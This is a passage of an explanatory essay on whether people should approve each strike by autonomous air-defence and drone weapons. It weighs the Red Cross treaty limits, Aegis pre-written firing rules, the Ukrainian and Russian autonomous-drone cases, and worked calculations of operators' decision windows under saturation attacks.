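Most of these arguments are weaker when the target is an incoming missile. A missile cannot surrender, and it remains a weapon throughout its flight. It has no dignity to violate, and the Red Cross itself says its ethical concerns are most acute for weapons that target people rather than uncrewed objects such as missiles. Nobody needs to answer for a successful interception. Escalation is also less likely, because when an interceptor explodes over the defender's own territory, the attacker loses only a missile it has already fired. Ramos accepts that autonomous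 weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace.

All of that assumes that the object is a missile. If it is an airliner, the context was misread, people are dead and someone has to answer for it, perhaps to another government. The moral case for human approval in missile defence therefore depends almost entirely on whether a person would catch such an error in the time available.

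### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its proposal would ban all those designed or used to attack people directly, but would ban those used against objects only if the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

The treaty would allow the remaining autonomous weapons within limits. They could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. A lorry borrowed by soldiers would not qualify, because it is a lawful target only while they are using it, and an identical lorry may be full of fleeing civilians. The treaty would also limit each weapon's operating time, area and number of engagements, and would confine its use to situations without civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able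 to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

These limits are needed because a weapon, once activated, can strike without further human approval, so the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful. Nobody can check that for a weapon that searches a city for vehicles for a week, but it is much easier to check for a gun that fires only at fast objects diving towards one ship during the next ten minutes.

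The proposal would allow many existing defences because the Red Cross modelled it on them. The Red Cross reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, mostly away from civilians, and that human operators supervise almost all of these weapons and can step in. The table shows how the proposed rules would apply to two invented but typical cases.

| Proposed rule | Warship's anti-missile gun on the open sea | Interceptor battery inside a city |
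| --- | --- | --- |
| No unpredictable weapons | Met if the crew knows what will trigger the gun | Doubtful if machine learning picks the targets |
| No direct attacks on people | Met | Met |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Met by missiles | Met by missiles and military drones |
| Limited time and area | Easy to meet | Possible, but raids may last all night |
| Limited number of engagements | Easy to meet | Difficult in a very large raid |
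| No civilians present | Met away from shipping lanes | Not met on the ground, even if the airspace is closed |
| Supervision and a way to switch off | Met | Met while the link works |

Air defences often protect places where civilians live. Read literally, the proposal's rule on civilians would stop the city battery from firing autonomously, even at a missile heading for an apartment block. The Red Cross does mention air exclusion zones as a way of keeping civilians out, which suggests that clearing the airspace might be enough, but falling debris would still endanger people below. The ban on unpredictable weapons could also affect newer counter-drone systems, because the Red Cross names machine learning as a likely source of unpredictability.

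A sentry gun that fires at people by itself would be illegal, while one that finds them and waits for an operator's order to fire would not count as an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross warns that the only difference between the two may be a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two recent cases have made the campaign for new rules more urgent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cited both in November 2026, days before states met in Geneva to discuss a treaty.

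The first is a Ukrainian test that reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. It was first reported on June 10, 2026, in a New Scientist article listed in Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area, switched to what their makers called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found, killing at least two Russian soldiers. The story is credible, but it rests largely on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. He says that his present firm took no part but that he has first-hand information, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. He also told New Scientist, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that there was no connection to the drones and no video. If so, someone must have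 established the deaths in another way, perhaps from a second drone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still called the test unconfirmed in August. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he wants Ukraine to relax its rule on final targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

The second case is better documented. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the victims and summarises an investigation by the New York Times. Operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round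 a building and exploded nearby.

The deaths are certain, but Ukrainian investigators have only inferred that the drone was autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes their evidence. The drones in the attack, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target the software could recognise. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own, but the photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

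Even if the investigators are right, the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leaves out an important human decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. The software was aiming at propane tanks and missed, so it didn't select the victims either. A human pilot with a live picture might have seen people and turned away, or might have steered round the building and caused a bigger explosion. The case is stronger evidence for the Red Cross limits than for human approval of every strike, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, civilians were close by, and nobody could call the drone back.

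Both cases were attacks, not protection missions. If the drones had waited for approval, the attackers might have lost a target, but the drones were not protecting anyone from an incoming missile.

### When waiting costs lives

The strongest argument against requiring approval rests on that difference. The hypothetical drone in the first section gave its operator 90 seconds to decide. Suppose that twelve arrive together. If the operator needs ten seconds for each, they can decide on nine in time, and the other three hit the base. A battery under veto could engage all twelve if it had enough interceptors, so anyone the three drones killed would have died because of a rule meant to protect human life.

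The main organisations answer this mostly by not applying the rule to missile defence. The Pentagon's directive exempts some weapons from senior review if they defend against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks with too many simultaneous threats to handle one at a time) and fire only at materiel targets. Human Rights Watch writes that such an exception "may be legitimate". It thereby concedes that missile defence is different, though its cautious remark is about a review procedure and does not endorse firing without approval. The Red Cross concedes more, since its limits would allow autonomous interception under supervision.

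However, the law may require a commander to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians by leaving time for a person to intervene. A commander who chooses a system too fast to supervise cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse.

The remaining demand, for approval when the target is a person, is often easier to meet. Someone running at 5 metres per second takes a minute to cross 300 metres of open ground, which is long enough for a guard to look at the screen and decide. A car at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds, which leaves much less time. Crewed aircraft are a harder case still, because they are fast and have people inside. The Red Cross counts fighter jets among the objects that are military by nature, so its proposal would let an autonomous weapon shoot one down with the pilot aboard if the other limits were met.

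## The case for setting the limits before the mission

Supporters of advance limits think people judge best before a mission starts. A commander then has days to study maps, consult lawyers and read test results, while an operator under attack may have only seconds to decide based on a symbol on a screen. On this view, the people who design, test and authorise the machine should make the important judgements, and an operator who watches it work may add very little.

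A live operator may even make things worse by giving a false impression of control. Devitt (2023) points out that people who supervise machines too fast to follow may be too afraid of blame to step in, even when things are going badly. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame anyway.

### Responsibility without approving each shot

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that describing a human as "in the loop" implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. One example is a future air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to find its target while out of radio contact. Nobody can call it back, but a commander authorised the use of force and an operator chose to launch, so people are accountable for the result, as they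 are with today's radar-guided missiles.

Uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers in a war zone are a harder case. The commander who approved the mission would be responsible for every missile the aircraft fired, without knowing in advance when they would fire or at which bomber. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could meet so many kinds of targets and situations. He suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomy works best on "cleaner" battlefields.

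The comparison with existing missiles is persuasive when little time passes between the decision and the effect. A missile that flies for a minute enters airspace that somebody has just assessed, but an aircraft that patrols for four hours may meet circumstances its commander never considered. The commander is equally responsible in both cases but knows much less in the second. Horowitz shows that someone can answer for a mistake, but not that advance authorisation prevents as many mistakes as live supervision would.

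### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct capable machines in much the same way. Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital.

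Engineers train, test and certify the vehicle for this kind of mission months in advance. On the day, the commander states the *intent*, to get the soldier to surgery while staying hidden and avoiding delay. The vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of the time, the risk of detection and the chance of a breakdown. The commander chooses the middle one and adds a *constraint*, that concealment matters more than speed. The *risk thresholds*, which are set next, require the vehicle to report at once if its exposure to detection rises too far, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Finally, the vehicle repeats the orders back so the commander can correct any misunderstanding before it leaves.

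After that, nobody supervises the vehicle from moment to moment. When it raises too much dust, it slows down and informs the commander. This adds 2 or 3 percent to the journey. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the request doesn't get through. Its fail-safe for a lost link is to act on the commander's intent, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this partway through. If the planned journey were 40 minutes, the vehicle would have had 2 minutes of discretion, and the detour would have added 2 minutes and 48 seconds.

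Few people would object to those 48 seconds. Carrying on is the safer default for an ambulance, because the casualty may die if it stops. The Pentagon's rule for weapons takes the opposite approach, requiring them to break off or ask for help if they cannot stay within their limits. A weapon that gave itself more freedom whenever it lost contact would be dangerous, especially as an enemy can cause the loss by jamming. Hepworth and colleagues intend their framework to cover weapons too, but their example doesn't include the fail-safe a weapon would need.

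They also acknowledge that engineers still lack a reliable way to turn a commander's intent into something a machine can act on. Studies of "shared understanding" between people and robots have measured only the human's side, so a commander has no good test of whether the machine has understood.

Devitt's earlier version relies more on paperwork. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would describe the machine's abilities, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, and who is responsible for what. Before signing it, commanders would rehearse in simulation, slowing down fast missions to examine each decision and speeding up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol. This is one of the better ideas in the literature because it gives people time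 to think about events that would otherwise happen too fast to follow or too slowly to hold their attention.

### Compulsory checkpoints

Annett and Giordano (2026), who work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity, accept part of this view in *Losing the Loop*. They define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system produces, either at the point of decision or through "upstream design authority". Designers and commanders who set limits beforehand can therefore count as involved, while an operator who passively monitors a screen does not.

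Annett and Giordano's model has five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software sorts data and a person makes every decision. At the fourth, the machine chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people exercise their authority through design and authorisation instead. Annett and Giordano warn that responsibility can then be spread so thinly that nobody really has it. They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that auditors can check.

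The checkpoints are the main practical difference from the design by Hepworth and colleagues, whose vehicle requests permission at a threshold but continues if nobody answers. A truly compulsory checkpoint would make it wait. Annett and Giordano don't say where the thresholds should be, so two officers could apply their model to the same battery and reach opposite conclusions. Breaking Defense (2026), in an article on the same approach, concedes that no clear standard exists for how much human involvement is enough.

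### Pre-written rules on Aegis warships

In 1983, the US Navy introduced Aegis, which connects a warship's radar to its weapons. *A Primer on Naval Theater Air Defense* (Maiorano, Carr and Bender, 1996) describes how operators control Aegis with programmable "if-then" statements. Each statement specifies an automatic or semi-automatic action based on facts about a radar track, such as its speed, altitude, range and response to an electronic identity check.

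An invented rule, with a condition for bearing (the direction of approach) added, might order the ship to fire if an object meets all of these conditions:

- it is faster than 250 metres per second;
- it is lower than 100 metres;
- it is within 20 kilometres;
- it is approaching from between west and north;
- it gives no friendly response to the identity check.

An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres does not meet the altitude condition, so under this rule the system would not attack it, even if its transponder had broken and a nervous crew had labeled it hostile.

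The Navy calls these rules "doctrine". Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that a ship's officers and senior sailors start drafting them months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Aegis has a manual setting and two partly automated ones that still require a person to fire. The fourth setting, Auto-Special, fires at any target that meets the rules unless someone intervenes. A captain can combine these settings, for example by requiring approval for shots at aircraft but letting the system fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning, unless someone intervenes.

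Only the captain may switch the rules on, unless the captain's written orders delegate that power to the officer on watch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that ships normally sail with the rules off. If the crew has prepared and tested them, activation takes seconds.

It matters who writes the limits. In 2003, crews of the Army's Patriot missile batteries could only choose among a handful of modes whose rules others had written years earlier. An Aegis captain has approved rules for a particular sea and a particular enemy, and so has a much better idea than those crews did of what the system will shoot at. But an Aegis crew also watches each engagement and can cut the power to the weapons. Aegis is therefore evidence for combining advance limits with a veto, and doesn't show that the live operator is unnecessary.

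### Testing as a form of control

A limit is useful only if the machine stays within it, so supporters of this view treat testing as part of control. When an Aegis ship reaches its patrol area, the crew switches on the rules with the weapons disabled and checks whether ordinary traffic would have triggered a shot. Australia treats testing as one stage in a "system of control", which it described to a UN expert group in 2019. The stages run from legal limits on design, through testing and certification, to the choice of weapons, the decision to deploy them, and targeting permissions. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) presents this system as a way to connect broad principles with measurable standards.

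Such measurement takes a lot of testing. Suppose a defence has a probability *p* of wrongly firing at each friendly aircraft that passes, and that the passes are independent. The chance of *n* passes without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need a clean run so long that a system with that error rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing it:

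0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* is about 3,000

If ten friendly aircraft pass each day, the system needs 300 days to encounter 3,000 of them. Simulation is faster, but it covers only situations that someone thought to include. A major software update may also make the earlier results irrelevant.

Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, points out that the Pentagon now requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, whereas it used to require testing to "ensure" the result. The new standard is weaker, but no finite test could have met the old one.

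### A drone defence for a power station

A hypothetical battery protecting a coastal nuclear power station could model its limits on real British flying rules. The UK Government's *Air Navigation (Restriction of Flying) (Nuclear Installations) Regulations 2016* put each site at the centre of a circle of restricted airspace. An earlier version gave the Sellafield nuclear site a radius of 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) and a ceiling of 2,200 feet (about 670 metres). The battery's own zone would be smaller, so that a pilot who strays just inside the restricted airspace isn't in immediate danger.

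At 23:30, a rescue helicopter flies in at 100 metres to lift a sailor off the rocks near the station. The table shows how each limit applies to the helicopter.

| Limit | Setting | Does it protect the helicopter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Fire only within 3 kilometres of the reactor | No, the rocks are inside |
| Altitude | Fire only below 500 metres | No |
| Hours | Fire only from 22:00 to 05:00 | No |
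| Excluded traffic | Never fire at an aircraft with a valid transponder code or on the air traffic controllers' list | Yes, if the transponder works or someone has listed the flight |
| Shut-off | Stop after six launches, or if the link to air traffic control fails for ten seconds | No, the link is working |

The battery fires on a rescue aircraft if its transponder has failed and the rescue was too urgent for anyone to add the flight to the list of excluded traffic. The shut-off condition doesn't prevent this because it only checks that the link works and can't detect that a flight is missing from the list.

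Exempting a helicopter by law is easier than getting a machine to apply the exemption. The UK Government's *Air Navigation (Restriction of Flying) (Remembrance Sunday) Regulations 2020* closed low airspace over central London for two hours but exempted aircraft flying for the police, the air ambulance service or the coastguard. Radar can't detect whom a helicopter works for, so an air-defence battery has to rely on a substitute, such as a transponder code, which can fail.

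The designers could add a size limit, so that the battery doesn't fire at anything as large as a helicopter. That would save the crew but would also let through a drone the size of a light aircraft. Or they could let the coastguard suspend the battery before each rescue. With ten 20-minute night rescues a year, the station would lose 200 minutes of cover out of about 153,000, or 0.13 percent. That is a small loss unless attackers learn to fake a distress call. Suspending the battery also puts a person back into the mission, but that person knows about the rescue and doesn't need to watch a screen.

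### Surprises and learned software

The helicopter illustrates the most common criticism of advance limits, that nobody can foresee everything. Devitt concedes that after more than 40 years of advance care directives in medicine, there is plenty of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change in ways the plans didn't cover. The reply is that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have thought through, and that its goals won't change. This is convincing for a gun on the open sea, but much less so for a battery on an inhabited coast.

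War makes the problem worse. As *Army of None* points out, a rehearsal with the weapons disabled shows only how the rules respond to peacetime traffic, and an enemy will look for gaps in the rules. If attackers discover the power station's 500-metre ceiling, they can approach at 520 metres and dive. At 50 metres per second, a vertical dive from there takes about ten seconds, which may not give an interceptor enough time to launch and reach the drone. Commanders can keep the limits secret and change them often, but each change needs new tests.

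Software that learns from examples is especially hard to test. A working paper for a United Nations expert group (2019) warned that limits on task, time and area reduce unpredictability only "to some extent", and that machine learning adds to it. Scharre describes experiments in which image-recognition networks identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. Training the networks to reject those images didn't solve the problem, because the researchers could always produce new images that fooled them. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but testers still can't try every image that an enemy might show it.

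Engineers can reduce this danger by keeping the outer limits separate from the learned software. A simple program can compare a target's position with the 3-kilometre circle and block any shot outside it, however the recognition software has classified the target. Mistaken identifications can then trigger shots only inside the zone. Such a mistake wastes an interceptor over empty sea, but could kill the crew of a rescue helicopter in the zone. The case for relying on advance limits therefore depends at least as much on keeping people out of the zone as on the quality of the software.

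### Limits that widen under pressure

Commanders under attack have good reasons to loosen their rules. Suppose a drone hits the power station at 05:30, and the manager extends the battery's hours to 07:00. Another arrives at 600 metres, so the manager raises the ceiling to 800. Each change is sensible, but after a few, the battery is operating in conditions that nobody tested. The fictional evacuation vehicle went further and exceeded its own limit, and the commander approved that afterwards. A unit that saw this regularly would start to treat the limits as advice.

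Designers can prevent a weapon from changing its own limits, and can make every extension of those limits expire after, say, 12 hours unless a named person renews it. Logs of the kind Annett and Giordano propose would help investigators see who changed what. But these measures don't give a commander more time to think during an attack, when the pressure to widen the limits is greatest.

Aegis crews partly solve that problem by also preparing the wider limits in advance. They write and test a separate set of rules for saturation attacks, which the captain can activate with one button. The captain still has to decide under pressure whether to press it, but has already decided what the ship may shoot at under those rules.

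## How much time a person has to decide

The time a captain has to press such a button, or an operator has to approve or stop a single shot, depends on a few distances and speeds. For the hypothetical drone in the first section, subtraction gave 90 seconds. The same reasoning gives a formula for any threat that flies straight at its target.

### The decision window

Let *D* be the distance at which the defenders detect the threat, *v* its speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *t* the time it takes to form a reliable track. The defenders must also intercept the threat no closer than a minimum distance, *M*, because debris from a missile that explodes 100 metres from a ship can still hit the ship.

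An interceptor takes *M*/*u* seconds to fly out to *M*. Meanwhile the threat covers a distance of *vM*/*u*, so the defenders must launch while it is still *M*(1 + *v*/*u*) away. Dividing the distance from first detection to that point by the threat's speed gives the time available, and tracking uses up *t* of it:

*W* = (*D* − *M*(1 + *v*/*u*)) / *v* − *t*

For a threat that flies low, the curve of the Earth often sets *D*. From a height *h*, the horizon is √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is, with a radius of about 8,500 kilometres. With heights in metres and *D* in kilometres, this gives:

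*D* ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile skimming the sea at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose the ship must stop the missile at least 2 kilometres out, its interceptors fly at 900 metres per second, and tracking takes 10 seconds. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the crew has about 73 seconds to decide. If it flies at 900 metres per second, they have about 16 seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by more than three-quarters because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take as long as before.

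The table applies the formula to other threats as well. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Threat | Detected at | Threat speed | Interceptor speed | Closest intercept | Tracking | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 27.6 km | 300 m/s | 900 m/s | 2 km | 10 s | 73 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 27.6 km | 900 m/s | 900 m/s | 2 km | 10 s | 16 s |
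| Small drone, detected early | 2 km | 20 m/s | 60 m/s | 200 m | 10 s | 77 s |
| Small drone, detected late | 500 m | 20 m/s | 60 m/s | 200 m | 10 s | 2 s |
| Mortar round | 3 km | 200 m/s | 1,000 m/s | 500 m | 5 s | 7 s |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 150 m | 300 m/s | 1,000 m/s | 10 m | 0 s | 0.5 s |

A slow drone detected late leaves defenders less time than a supersonic missile. The rocket leaves a vehicle's crew half a second even if tracking is instantaneous, and less than one second at half the speed. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so the crew could react to the rocket but not judge anything about it.

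Using the whole window can also mean losing the chance of a second shot. Suppose the crew wants to be able to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses, and needs three seconds to see the result. An interceptor launched as soon as tracking ends meets the supersonic missile about 9 kilometres out, which leaves time for another launch. If the operator takes more than about six seconds over the first decision, the second launch comes too late. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, losing the second shot lowers the chance of stopping the missile from 96 percent to 80 percent. The crew could fire two at once instead, but this wastes an interceptor whenever the first would have hit.

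### Decision times in the Red Sea and Ukraine

In late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia in Yemen, began firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS's *60 Minutes* (transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*) that these missiles travel at about 3,000 miles per hour (1,340 metres per second) and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason told the programme that his ship detects them when they are one to two minutes away.

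Those figures are compatible. If the missile is a minute away, tracking might take 10 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second would need 20 seconds to meet it 20 kilometres from the ship. The missile would cover those last 20 kilometres in about 15 seconds, which leaves about 15 seconds of the minute to decide.

The captain of another destroyer, the USS Carney, gave a similar figure of nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to confirm that the missile was inbound and within reach, and that no sailors were on deck where a launch could hurt them. The Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during its deployment and faced 19 threats on one day in October 2023.

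These are captains' estimates from ships that came home safely, and they don't include an error rate. The officers also did not describe their ships' Aegis settings, so some of the decisions may have been about whether to stop an automatic shot. Still, the estimates are good evidence that a trained crew can decide in 10 to 20 seconds when the question is fairly easy, as it was here because no friendly aircraft falls towards a destroyer at 1,340 metres per second.

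Threats that get closer leave far less time. The day before the television crew visited the Mason, another destroyer had to fire its last-resort gun, the Phalanx, at a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have hit in a little over five seconds. If the gun's radar needs two seconds to track the missile, and its shells fly at 1,000 metres per second and have to stop the missile at least 500 metres out, a person has about one second to decide.

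Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from vehicles with machine guns, have much less time to react as Russia's drones become faster. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*, reports that their reaction time can fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds. One team told the Kyiv Independent that it had "five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a low-flying drone. The original Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres per hour, and RazomUA's *Every Second Enemy Drone is a Kamikaze*, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, gives 600 for the jet-powered Geran-5. Speed rises a little over threefold while reaction time falls tenfold, possibly because finding and tracking a drone takes the same time however fast it flies. For example, if a drone covers 4 kilometres between detection and the last useful moment to fire, and the team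 needs 18 seconds to find and track it, the time left falls from about 60 seconds to 6.

Stopping a mistaken attack can take much longer than approving a correct one. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighter jets within about a minute, destroying one and narrowly missing another. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that the officer on watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes. A veto must take effect before launch or, at the latest, while the missile is in the air, and a person can use it only after realising that something is wrong.

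### Twenty drones in a minute

The formula covers one threat at a time, but attackers can send many at once. Suppose 20 drones arrive together, the window is 60 seconds, and an operator needs 5 seconds to check each one. Checking all 20 would take 100 seconds, so the operator can check only 12 in time. If the system needs approval before it acts against each drone, the other eight get through.

Three changes would help. A second operator raises the capacity to 24 drones, provided that the software gives each operator different drones to check. The software could also sort the 20 drones into four groups with similar courses and speeds. If each group takes 10 seconds to approve, one operator finishes in 40 seconds. However, that leaves two seconds per drone, and a friendly aircraft on a similar course could end up in one of the groups. The third change is to detect the drones 40 seconds earlier.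 This means detecting the original Shahed only 2.1 kilometres farther away, but a drone flying at 600 kilometres per hour 6.7 kilometres farther away.

The time an operator has for each decision depends more on how closely together the drones arrive than on how many are sent. Janes reports an estimate that Russia used 175 Shaheds against Kyiv on the night of June 16–17, 2025. At five seconds per drone, one operator would need less than 15 minutes in total. If the drones arrived evenly over several hours, that person could approve every engagement with time to spare. A commander who plans for the nightly total will therefore underestimate the danger when many drones arrive within a few minutes.

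The operator isn't always the bottleneck, either. Euromaidan Press' *Shahed drones now dive like missiles* (2025) states that Ukrainian missile systems can track at most 20 targets. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* (2025) describes a Patriot battery that faced 75 drones in succession and was damaged even though the defenders shot down 73. In the example with 20 drones, a battery with only ten interceptors ready to fire loses nothing by requiring approval, because the operator can check ten targets in 50 seconds. Requiring approval leads to more deaths in a raid only if the defence has spare radar capacity and ammunition while it waits for a person.

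### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine now uses cheap drones to destroy other drones, partly because missiles are too expensive to fire at every Shahed. RUSI traces the method to the summer of 2024, when pilots used small drones with onboard cameras to hunt slow Russian reconnaissance aircraft. Those drones climbed too slowly to catch Shaheds reliably. Britain and Ukraine developed a faster one, called Octopus.

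Sources disagree about what people still do when an Octopus drone intercepts a target. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, claims that Octopus can detect and destroy drones without a human approving each intercept, but gives no source. RUSI's more specific account says that Octopus uses image recognition to guide itself in the last part of its flight. In Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*, Ukraine's General Staff likewise describes an automatic target-tracking module. These two accounts are the better evidence, and they suggest that Octopus takes over once someone has sent it after a target.

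The division of labour between operator and machine is clearer for another interceptor, whose maker the government has not named. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Next-generation interceptors* (June 2026) that this system automates 95 percent of an interception and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator follows targets on a screen, selects one and orders the attack. The system then flies the drone to the area and identifies, tracks and destroys the target.

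An operator still approves the interception, although headlines called it autonomous. The remaining 5 percent includes the decision to use force. The operator approves a track on a screen, and the drone then has to find the matching object with its own sensors. If a friendly aircraft is nearby, the drone could select it by mistake, even if the approval was sensible.

Manufacturers are trying to automate more. RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) presents LITAVR as the first fully autonomous drone interceptor, able to take off and chase its target by itself. A drone can do both after a person has chosen the target, so "fully autonomous" doesn't necessarily mean that it attacks without human approval. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, with evidence up to about the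 end of 2024, found through interviews that people still made the engagement decisions and that drones seldom located, selected and attacked targets on their own. The technology has advanced considerably since then, but in the ministry's 2026 description a person still chooses the target.

Automatic guidance helps most by freeing the operator from steering. An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second needs about a minute to cover 5 kilometres. If a pilot has to steer each interceptor all the way, stopping 20 drones that arrive together takes 20 pilots. If the operator only has to select each target, and each selection takes five seconds, one person can start 12 interceptions in that minute. Ukraine can therefore relieve much of the pressure of a mass attack while still having a person approve each target.

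Jet-powered drones are harder to fit into this arrangement. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, quotes the Ukrainian air force on how common they have become, although slower drones still outnumbered them overall in August. Suppose the defenders detect a drone 20 kilometres away, need 20 seconds to track it, and want the same interceptor to meet it at least 5 kilometres out. The operator has about 209 seconds to decide if the drone is an original Shahed, but only 7.5 seconds if it flies at 600 kilometres per hour, because the interceptor is much slower than the faster drone and must launch while it is still more than 15 kilometres away.

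Faster interceptors restore some of that time. *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (Militarnyi, November 2026) reported that one had chased down a jet drone. But a third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). That rate doesn't measure how many got through because an operator was slow, since an interceptor can also miss, arrive late or be in the wrong place.

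### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it but would have to notify Congress, and the law would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

ARI argues that people cannot form even a minimal understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that more time adds little. It relies partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to take in the traffic around them. That study is weak support for a rule about weapons, because a driver sees a familiar kind of scene directly, while an air-defence operator sees symbols that software has already interpreted and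 may need to ask another unit whether it has aircraft in the area.

ARI also says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot friendly-fire cases of 2003, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. This doesn't directly contradict a five-second decision window, because the ten seconds cover the whole engagement, but it suggests that five seconds is a very low minimum. ARI calls five seconds necessary rather than sufficient. Even minutes may not be enough, as they weren't for the crew that shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988.

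Most of the defences in the table could comply. A ship facing the subsonic missile would have 68 seconds left over, and one facing the supersonic missile would have 11, though the wait would use up nearly all the time available for a second shot. The mortar defence would have two seconds left. The vehicle's defence could not comply, because the rocket would hit the tank several seconds before the wait ended, and neither could the defence against the late-detected drone. The rule therefore needs an exception for time-critical defence.

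However, ARI does not define "time-critical" by a number of seconds, so a manufacturer could claim the exception for almost any air defence. The rule would then mainly cover attacks and sentry guns, where five seconds is needlessly short. The runner in the earlier example takes a minute to cross 300 metres, which gives a guard time for a much longer look. Congress could instead require developers to calculate how much time each type of threat leaves for a decision, and exempt a weapon only against threats that leave less than, say, ten seconds.

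The five-second minimum has another gap when many drones attack together. If 20 appear, their countdowns can run at the same time, and the weapon can fire at all 20 after five seconds, though the operator has had time to check only one. To guarantee five seconds of attention for every target, the law would have to limit how many countdowns one person can have at once.

### Approval, a veto or neither

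Judging whether to veto a shot takes as long as judging whether to approve it, because the operator reads the same symbols and has to reach the same conclusion. A veto saves time only because the operator can skip the obvious cases. If 17 of 20 drones are plainly hostile, the operator can let the machine fire on those and spend 20 seconds on each of the three doubtful ones. This works well if the software correctly identifies which drones are doubtful.

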